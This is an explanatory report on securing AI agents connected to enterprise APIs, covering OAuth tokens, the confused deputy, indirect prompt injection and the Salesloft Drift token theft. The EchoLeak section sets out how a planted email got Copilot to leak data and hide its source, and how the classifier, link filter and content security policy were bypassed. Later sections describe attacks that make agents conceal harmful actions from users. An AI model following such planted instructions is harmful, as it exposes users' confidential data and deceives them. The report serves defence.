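# Security of AI agents connected to external APIs and enterprise systems

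## How an agent calls an outside service

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, including calls to other software. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, code repositories and payment systems. The connection usually runs through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. The agent makes these requests with a credential that somebody in the company gave it. Many of the security problems arise because the agent holds this credential while it reads text that outsiders wrote.

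The model takes in text and produces text, and has no connection of its own to any of these systems. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's input, executes its requests and keeps the records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, points out that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on; isolation depends on the environment around the harness. A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or creating a payment, and a tool call is the model's structured request to use one. Some tools come from outside servers, which agents reach through the open Model Context Protocol (MCP).

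### The loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or one or more tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call contains an identifier, the tool's name and arguments in the format the developer defined for that tool. The application runs the operation and sends the result back with the whole conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

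Sending the model the whole conversation so far matters for security because a sentence the agent reads at its second step can still influence what it does at its fortieth. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends every tool result to the end of the previous prompt, so each new prompt contains the old one in full. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened.

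### One payment

Suppose a company runs an invoice agent. It reads emails from suppliers, finds the matching purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and calls a payments API. Company policy requires a person to approve any payment above $5,000. A furniture supplier sends an invoice for $4,200.

1. The harness fetches the email and places its text, with the attached invoice, in the model's context, which is the text the model works from.
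2. The model emits a tool call to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the search and adds the record to the context.
3. The model emits a second call, to create a payment, with the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the invoice number as arguments.
4. The harness checks the form of the call: the tool exists, the required fields are there, the amount is a number. It compares the amount with the approval limit, attaches an access token and sends the request.
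5. The payments API examines the token, works out whether its holder may make this payment, and makes it.
6. The API returns a payment reference, which the harness adds to the context.
7. The harness saves the workflow state, the record of where the task stands: steps done, results, approvals given and what comes next.

The security of the call depends on what input the agent receives, whose credential the call carries, what the service authorises, what the service returns, and what the harness saves.

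The company controls only part of what the agent receives. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write to it. The purchase order is better evidence because it sits in the company's own database, but its reliability depends on which people and programs can edit that database.

The credential determines who the agent appears to be. The harness might hold the agent's own token, the token of the clerk who started the task, or a key that six other agents also use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share between agents or protect badly. OpenAI advises companies to keep credentials out of the model's context altogether. A model can copy anything in its context into the arguments of a tool call. In the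 invoice agent, the harness attaches the token only after the model has finished its part.

Authorisation requires more than the format check in step 4, because a well-formed payment to the wrong account would pass that check. The strength of the 5,000-dollar rule also depends on where it is enforced. If the rule appears only in the model's written instructions, nothing forces the model to follow it. If the harness enforces it in code, it holds whatever the model outputs, but a thief who has copied the token can bypass the harness by calling the payments API directly. If the payments API enforces it, it applies to both the agent's calls and the thief's. OpenAI recommends this last arrangement, with controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Even then, a limit on single payments would not stop the agent from paying an 8,000-dollar invoice in two halves.

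A service's response can also contain text written by strangers. A payment record may include a memo line that the supplier filled in, and a compromised service could return anything. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that tool connections run both ways, so a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model.

Finally, the harness needs to save its state so that it can pause a task and resume it later. If the supplier had asked for a larger sum, such as 7,500 dollars, the harness would have had to wait for a manager's approval, perhaps over a weekend. According to Vaughan's (2026) technical blog post *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code*, Codex keeps its conversations in a database, and a user can resume them after a restart, copy them or roll them back. A saved copy of this kind is called a checkpoint. Somebody who can edit the invoice agent's checkpoint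 can add an approval that no manager gave, and a harness that doesn't verify its records will then pay the invoice.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) divides much the same path into four boundaries: prompts, tools, data and context. Rajagopalan works for a security vendor, MACAW Security, and the paper presents its own protective system, but the division is sensible. The paper treats any state that the application reports about itself as untrusted, and requires cryptographic proof that an earlier step took place before a later one may start. However, credentials and permissions should be listed separately, because a stolen token and one that grants too much access need different fixes.

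### How this differs from an ordinary API client

Conventional programs have long paid invoices through APIs, and to an engineer, an agent that does the same can look similar. Anthropic tells developers that they can integrate tool use like any other typed interface, except that the caller is a language model, which picks the function based on the conversation.

In a conventional program, the developer fixes the sequence of calls in advance, and a supplier's email can only fill in values such as an amount or a date. An agent chooses its calls at run time, partly from text written by strangers. A reviewer can tell from the agent's code which calls it can make, but not which ones it will make, so the worst case depends on what the agent's credential permits and on the controls around it.

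OpenAI gives an example of invoice processing that involves no attacker. A company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee who noticed would recognise renewal as a new commitment and refer the decision to a manager. Conventional software would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewal would help it process the invoices, and try to pay. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the company never authorised anyone to renew the contract. OpenAI calls the missing control task-scoped authority, meaning permission tied to the assigned task rather than to everything the credential can technically reach.

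### Tokens and scopes

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may perform the requested action on a particular resource. A payments API can authenticate a request from the invoice agent and still refuse it because the agent isn't authorised to make that payment.

Many web services use OAuth 2.0 for delegated access. Before such schemes, a person who wanted one service to act on her data in another had to hand over her password. This gave the first service all of her access, and she could revoke it only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) replaces the password with a separate credential and defines four roles. In the invoice case, the company is the resource owner, the agent's harness is the client, the payments API is the resource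 server, and an authorisation server issues the credentials. The company approves the access. The client then takes evidence of that approval to the authorisation server, receives an access token, and presents the token to the payments API with each request.

An access token has a specific scope and lifetime. The scope is the set of actions and data the token permits. For example, one scope might cover reading the payment history and another creating payments. Lifetimes are often short, and the sample token in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) lasts one hour. The service returns an error if the token has expired or if its scope is too narrow for the request.

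When the access token expires, the client can use a refresh token to get a new one without asking the resource owner again. Refresh tokens usually last longer than access tokens, and the client sends them only to the authorisation server. A thief can use a stolen access token only until it expires, but may be able to use a stolen refresh token to keep renewing access. If the original client can prove its identity, however, OAuth's rules let only that client use the refresh token, so the thief also needs the client's secret.

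The tokens that Jones and Hardt describe are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If somebody copies the invoice agent's token out of a log file, the payments API cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Jones and Hardt therefore discourage clients from putting tokens in web addresses, which servers tend to log.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, issued updated security guidance for OAuth in January 2025. It recommends sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a sender that can also prove it holds a secret. It also applies least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Each token should cover as few resources and actions as possible, and the receiving server should verify on every request that the token was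 meant for that server, action and resource. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that instead check permissions once at start-up and keep relying on an outdated "allow".

None of this settles the subscription case. A scope that lets an agent create payments normally lets it pay any supplier available through the API. Permission to pay a particular invoice only if it matches a particular purchase order is much narrower, and somebody has to build the check for it.

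### Instructions hidden in data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or an API response, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system can still influence the model by hiding a line in the CV that tells it to approve the CV for interview.

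Prompt injection differs from ordinary invoice fraud because it changes what the agent is doing. Text in an attachment might direct an agent processing an invoice to search the mailbox for other suppliers' contracts and send them to an outside address. A forged invoice with a false bank account only supplies false information, which can fool a clerk as easily as a model.

A similar problem, SQL injection, affects programs that use SQL, a language for querying databases. If a program pastes whatever a visitor typed into a web form straight into a query, the database can run that text as a command. Web developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the text as a value and never execute it. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it receives the developer's instructions, the supplier's email and the result of the last tool call as one sequence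 of tokens (fragments of text, not credentials), from which it predicts the next token.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. Bolin explains that every item in Codex's initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. David C accepts that labels and training can make injection harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. Rajagopalan and Rao go further and write that the model processes prompts and documents identically. That is probably an overstatement for models trained to weigh the two differently. It makes little practical difference, because an attacker can rephrase a planted instruction in endless ways and needs only one version to work. David C concludes, as a judgement about how these models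 work, that injection may never have a complete cure.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

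Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output code was correct until the compiler received its licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, but it could not specify which authority to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its caller and is induced by the caller to use that authority on the caller's behalf.

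Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To direct output to a file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and ordinary users don't have one for the billing records.

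The invoice agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it reads what suppliers write and can make payments from the company's account that they cannot. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only at deployment. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

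David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and a comparison with the Tymshare compiler suggests why. A programmer could in principle go through each place where that compiler wrote a file and specify whose authority applied. But a model generates a tool call from its whole context, and nothing in the call reliably records which sentence led to it.

He therefore favours limits on what the system can do. He cites a simple rule, from an exchange on X between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the rule were applied literally, an invoice agent that had just read a supplier's email could do only what the supplier could do, so it could not pay the invoice. A person, or a separate component that never saw the email, would have to make the payment,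 and the company would lose some of the convenience it wanted from an agent.

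## Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak: instructions hidden in an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites, copies the passages that seem relevant into the model's context, and writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, anyone who can email an employee can add to the material it searches.

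In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, used this gap to build an attack they called EchoLeak. A single email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. It became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

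### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The email first had to turn up in Copilot's searches. An email about one subject would normally surface only when the victim asked about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on ordinary office topics, such as leave of absence and onboarding new staff, and repeated their instructions in every section. An employee who asked Copilot about the leave policy could then bring the attacker's text into the model's context alongside the genuine policy.

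The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive item in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot put that address into its answer as the location of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the sensitive item to the attacker's server as part of the request. The attack worked even though Copilot had no tool for emailing data out of the company. Anything in the model's context could be leaked this way, including earlier chat messages and any document that the search had fetched.

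The first of Microsoft's several controls was a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they reached Copilot. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. People at work often email each other to ask for information, so a classifier that blocked such wording would also block a lot of genuine mail.

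Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers. However, the answers use Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting that offers more than one way to write a link or an image. The filter recognised the usual way but missed others. The remaining defence was the browser's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the Copilot page may load images. The policy blocked the attacker's own server but allowed many Microsoft domains. The researchers searched these and found a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server.

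Finally, Copilot usually cites the documents behind an answer, which could have alerted the victim. The attacker wrote in the email that its recipient should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite the email.

These controls looked for signs of an attack, such as suspicious wording or an unfamiliar domain, but did not limit what an outsider's email could make the model do with the company's documents. Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation". It is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, with Copilot in the role of the compiler. Ravia also classes the attack as indirect prompt injection. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

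Similar attacks predate EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them to what he calls the lethal trifecta, the combination in one system of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

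### Microsoft's fix

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, and says customers need to take no action. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft was well placed to look for earlier attacks because it runs both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion. The only reported use of EchoLeak is a demonstration against the live product.

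Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records list the attack as requiring no privileges and no user action.

Less is public about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed published material and did not reproduce the attack. They write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. The first change blocks the routes the researchers found for sending data out. The second comes closer to addressing the cause, but it makes Copilot less useful because employees also want help with mail from outside.

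Similar flaws have appeared since. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw that let an outsider obtain information over the network, again with a score of 9.3 and no known exploitation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so the victim's company might have had no trace of it on its machines. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

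### Three layers of input validation

Ravia argues that traditional vulnerabilities usually come from poor input validation, and that inputs to a language model are extremely hard to validate because they have no fixed structure. This is true of emails, but much of what an agent handles is structured, and the invoice agent from the previous section shows how much of it can be validated.

The simplest layer checks the types, ranges and allowed values in a call. The harness can require that the amount in a payment call is a positive number, that the company uses the currency, that the account number has the right length and check digits, and that the call contains no extra fields. This stops garbled calls and leaves less room for injection, since nobody can hide a sentence in a field that accepts only a number. But a correctly formed payment to a thief still passes, and these checks can do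 little about the email itself, which has to be free text.

Checks on form work better when they list what to allow rather than what to block. Copilot's link filter removed links written in one notation but let others through. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only a small, safe subset of Markdown in the model's output and dropping the rest.

A second layer checks meaning by comparing the values with the company's records. It checks that the supplier exists, the bank account is the one on file, the amount matches the purchase order, and the company has not already paid the invoice. These checks would stop the forged invoice with a false bank account, however convincing its text. They could also catch the agent that pays an 8,000-dollar invoice in two halves, if the harness applies the approval limit to the total paid against a purchase order rather than to each payment.

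Such checks work only if the agent cannot change the records they rely on. If the invoice agent may also update suppliers' details, a planted instruction can make it replace the account number before paying, and the payment will then match the file. The checks are also weak where the company has no record of the right answer. If an email makes the agent search the mailbox for other suppliers' contracts, there is no purchase order to compare the search with. EchoLeak was such a case, because the victim had the right to read every document that Copilot read for her.

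The third layer covers what outside services return. The harness can check that the supplier and amount in the payments API's reply match the request, and it can discard every field the task doesn't need. Removing text is safer than inspecting it, so if the agent only has to know that the payment went through, the harness can remove the supplier's memo line before the reply reaches the model.

Some free text has to stay, such as the body of the supplier's email. The company can strip links and images from it and run a detector over the rest. Detectors catch crude or familiar instructions but often miss ones that read like ordinary business messages. A detector usually has only the text, so it can't check whether the company has the policy that the text cites. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got an instruction to delete a file past a detector from the firm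 Protect AI by presenting the deletion as a company rule for rescheduled meetings.

### What a 99% filter lets through

Suppose a detector stops 99% of injection attempts, and an attacker sends the invoice agent 500 variants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the detector stops every one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

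On average, five get through, and the attacker has an even chance of getting at least one through after 69 attempts. With a detector that stops 99.9%, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through falls to about 39%, and with 99.99% to about 5%. An attempt that gets past the detector can still fail, because the model may ignore the instruction or a later check may stop the payment.

Real attempts are not independent. Variants of the same idea tend to fail together, which helps the defender. If the attacker sends an identical email 500 times and the detector always gives the same text the same verdict, the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 1%. Averages can also hide differences between tasks. If an agent is easy to hijack in some tasks and almost impossible to hijack in others, further attempts mostly add successes in tasks where the attacker has already succeeded.

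Test results for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude show the pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) report success rates for one attempt and for many. The fourth column below shows the rate for many attempts calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming attempts are independent.

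| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% | Schneier |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% | Schneier |

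The other consequence is that an attacker can learn from each failure and reuse each success. Against a determined attacker this probably matters more, because the 99% figure describes a particular collection of attacks and doesn't apply to someone who keeps rewording an instruction until the detector accepts it. An outsider who emails a company gets little feedback on what failed, but can often subscribe to the same product and test attacks privately.

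### Measured success rates

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. In the original evaluations, attackers' success rates had been near zero against most of them. Against the tuned attacks, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. In the automated versions of the attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored the results and revised the texts.

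Detectors did little better than the other defences. The loop beat Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor in over 90% of cases, and a fourth detector, PIGuard, in 71%. Two other defences, which mark trusted text or repeat the user's request, had kept success rates as low as 1% against a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who between them succeeded in every case tested.

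The design deliberately favours the attacker. The team assumed large computing resources and tested whether a defence could fail, but did not measure how few resources an attack needed. Against the detectors, the loop also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a fraudster emailing an accounts department would not see. The results are good evidence against trusting a detector's advertised rate, but they don't show how likely a malicious email is to work in practice.

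*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Gray Swan ran it with AI developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email, in a task that was already under way. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user concealed this.

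About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model failed at least once. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not run out of attacks that worked. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

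Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. But this bound mostly applies to attacks that stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those passed the concealment test. Attacks that aren't hidden can still do damage. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the company loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

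Newer models resist attacks much better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Injections through outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. In a benchmark built from that competition, most models failed almost every test within ten queries. By mid-2026, according to TechFeed, Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what that benchmark could measure. It was replaced by one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. Schneier quotes July 2026 attack success rates for 15 attempts of 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded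 across 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser.

The improvement is probably real, but these results come from Anthropic's own system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks were also already written, and Gray Swan shares with each developer the competition attacks that worked on that developer's models. Weights & Biases reported that in an early US government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks from a joint exercise with the British institute raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Opus 5 may resist new attacks better, but a fixed benchmark can't test that.

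Results also depend on the kind of agent. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. A company choosing a model for an invoice agent needs failure rates for attacks through tools and outside content, but may not find them. In May 2026, VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models and only one score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which covered connectors.

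### The case for filters

An imperfect filter can still be worth running. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Older safeguards barely lowered the rate, to 7.6%, but improved ones cut it to 1.4%. The reduction was proportionally smaller for Opus 4.6 in the graphical-interface test, where safeguards cut the rate of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, and call them a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence.

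A detector can also serve as an alarm. In the example with 500 variants, it blocks about 495 of them, and a company that reads its alerts could block the sender long before the last one arrives. An attacker can avoid this by testing the attack elsewhere first, but that takes time and skill. EchoLeak took effort even though the defences failed. The researchers got past the classifier easily, but getting around the content security policy took what Ravia calls "tedious digging" through Microsoft's services. Their first way around the policy, through SharePoint, still required the victim to accept an invitation.

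Stricter filters also flag more genuine messages. If the invoice mailbox receives 1,000 genuine messages a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review ten messages daily or suppliers go unpaid. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors could not catch the businesslike instructions without flagging many more harmless texts.

How much residual risk a company can accept depends on what the agent can do. A 2% attack success rate may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies for a clerk to read, but not for one that can send money to any bank account. The second agent needs limits that hold even when the detector and the model both fail, such as a payment service that accepts only bank accounts on file, or a design that prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

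## Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens for connected systems

An attacker who has an agent's credentials does not need to get past its model. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and to other services such as email.

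The connected services accepted the attackers' requests because the stolen tokens were valid. The attackers did not use hidden instructions to trick a model, so a model that resisted every injection in the previous section's benchmarks would not have stopped any of these requests.

### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Months earlier, from March through June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which held source code, according to a company statement quoted by SecurityWeek. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift application environments. Salesloft told CyberScoop that the attackers then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft did not explain how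 they got into the GitHub account. An AWS key left in a repository would explain how they moved from GitHub to AWS, but that is a guess.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response firm Mandiant, describe how attackers tracked as UNC6395 queried customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August at the latest until at least 18 August. The attackers first counted the records of each kind, including users, sales opportunities and support cases, and then exported large volumes of data. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. Many requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. One program was labelled "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests it was built to work through many companies in turn.

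Google judged that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Support cases can contain these secrets because customers who report a fault sometimes paste in the key that isn't working. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the affected companies it covered searched the exposed data themselves and warned customers whose secrets they found in support tickets. The attackers could therefore use the theft from one supplier to reach its customers' customers.

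The damage also depended on what each token permitted. Google found on 28 August that the attackers had used tokens for a second integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens worked only for mailboxes that a company had specifically connected to Drift. The software company Elastic, for example, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox. Elastic had received no notice that it was affected and found the mailbox through its own investigation.

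Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number probably lies between these figures, because the attackers may not have reached every organisation in Google's count and some affected companies may not have disclosed the impact.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google separately revoked the Drift Email tokens after discovering their misuse. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline temporarily, and Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's other software on 7 September.

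Drift kept tokens where an intruder could copy them, and anyone with the Salesforce tokens could export records in bulk from anywhere. Google wrote that the theft did not stem from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform and that nobody had compromised Google Workspace itself. Salesloft said that Drift had no weakness either. These statements may be true in the narrow sense that no one exploited a bug in the products.

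### The life of a credential

A credential passes through five stages: issue, storage, use, renewal and revocation. Agents tend to make each of them harder to control.

When a credential is issued, somebody decides what it permits. With conventional software, that is usually an engineer, and a security team may review the decision. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, head of the identity security company Token Security, observes that business users often create agents themselves. Many of them know only passwords and API keys. They decide what the agent can access when they set it up, outside the normal review, and later users see a helpful assistant but not the connection behind it.

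A harness that connects to several tools often reads their credentials from a configuration file, and developers sometimes publish that file with their code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. It notes that some quickstart guides tell developers to paste credentials into these files.

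Coding agents can create such files without the developer noticing. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes findings by Apiiro, an application security company, about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. When the agent asks permission to run a terminal command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore this file, but that rule is not copied to other machines with the project.

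Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. Only about 2% of the repositories exposed anything sensitive, but the secrets included a cloud administrator's key and the owner password for a database of medical records. Ordinary scanners missed many of the secrets because they look for the distinctive format of a key, and a password typed into a command has no set format. Anthropic said it was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

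Using a credential can create more copies of it. The invoice agent's model never sees its token, but a coding agent that writes its own terminal commands may have to include a password in them. The password then becomes part of the context, which the harness sends to the model again at every step and may save in a log or checkpoint. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and the notes agents leave for whoever takes over a task.

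Credentials are awkward to renew because agents work when nobody is there to sign in. An agent that processes invoices overnight, for example, needs a refresh token or a key that doesn't expire. Expiry can also cause outages. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, a network administrator describes a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. The company kept almost no records for non-human accounts and took a long time to find the cause.

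Companies often revoke an agent's credentials late or never. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually tells somebody to close her accounts, but nothing prompts anyone to close an abandoned agent's accounts. OpenAI warns that even after a task is ended, a token may remain valid if the agent has already passed it to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A company that suspects its invoice agent therefore has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials, then check for payments that another service has queued.

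### Two sets of figures from vendors

1Password, which sells password management software and is building a credential broker for agents, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security reports that 46% of the developers surveyed were running agents in production. Of all respondents, 71% said their agents could access sensitive information, and at about four in ten organisations, agents had accessed data they were not approved to use. Among developers, 40% gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files.

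A third of the developers who used agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident linked to non-human accounts with too many permissions. Non-human accounts also include the service accounts of conventional programs, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent was responsible. Forty-seven percent of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a webpage, email or other content. Both figures are self-reported, and employees at one large company could be describing the same incident.

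Token Security measured agents rather than opinions, and found that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used since their creation but still had live credentials. The chatbots used hard-coded credentials rather than OAuth for 51% of their external actions. The interview quotes both percentages without a sample size. They may also overstate the danger, since a chatbot that somebody built quickly and forgot might have access to very little. But the company gains nothing by keeping an unused chatbot's credential.

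Both vendors argue that developers will keep choosing the insecure route until the secure one is easier. They benefit from this argument because they sell the easier route, but Apelblat gives a plausible explanation for it. Pasting in a key is the fastest way to make a demonstration work, and the security problems come later.

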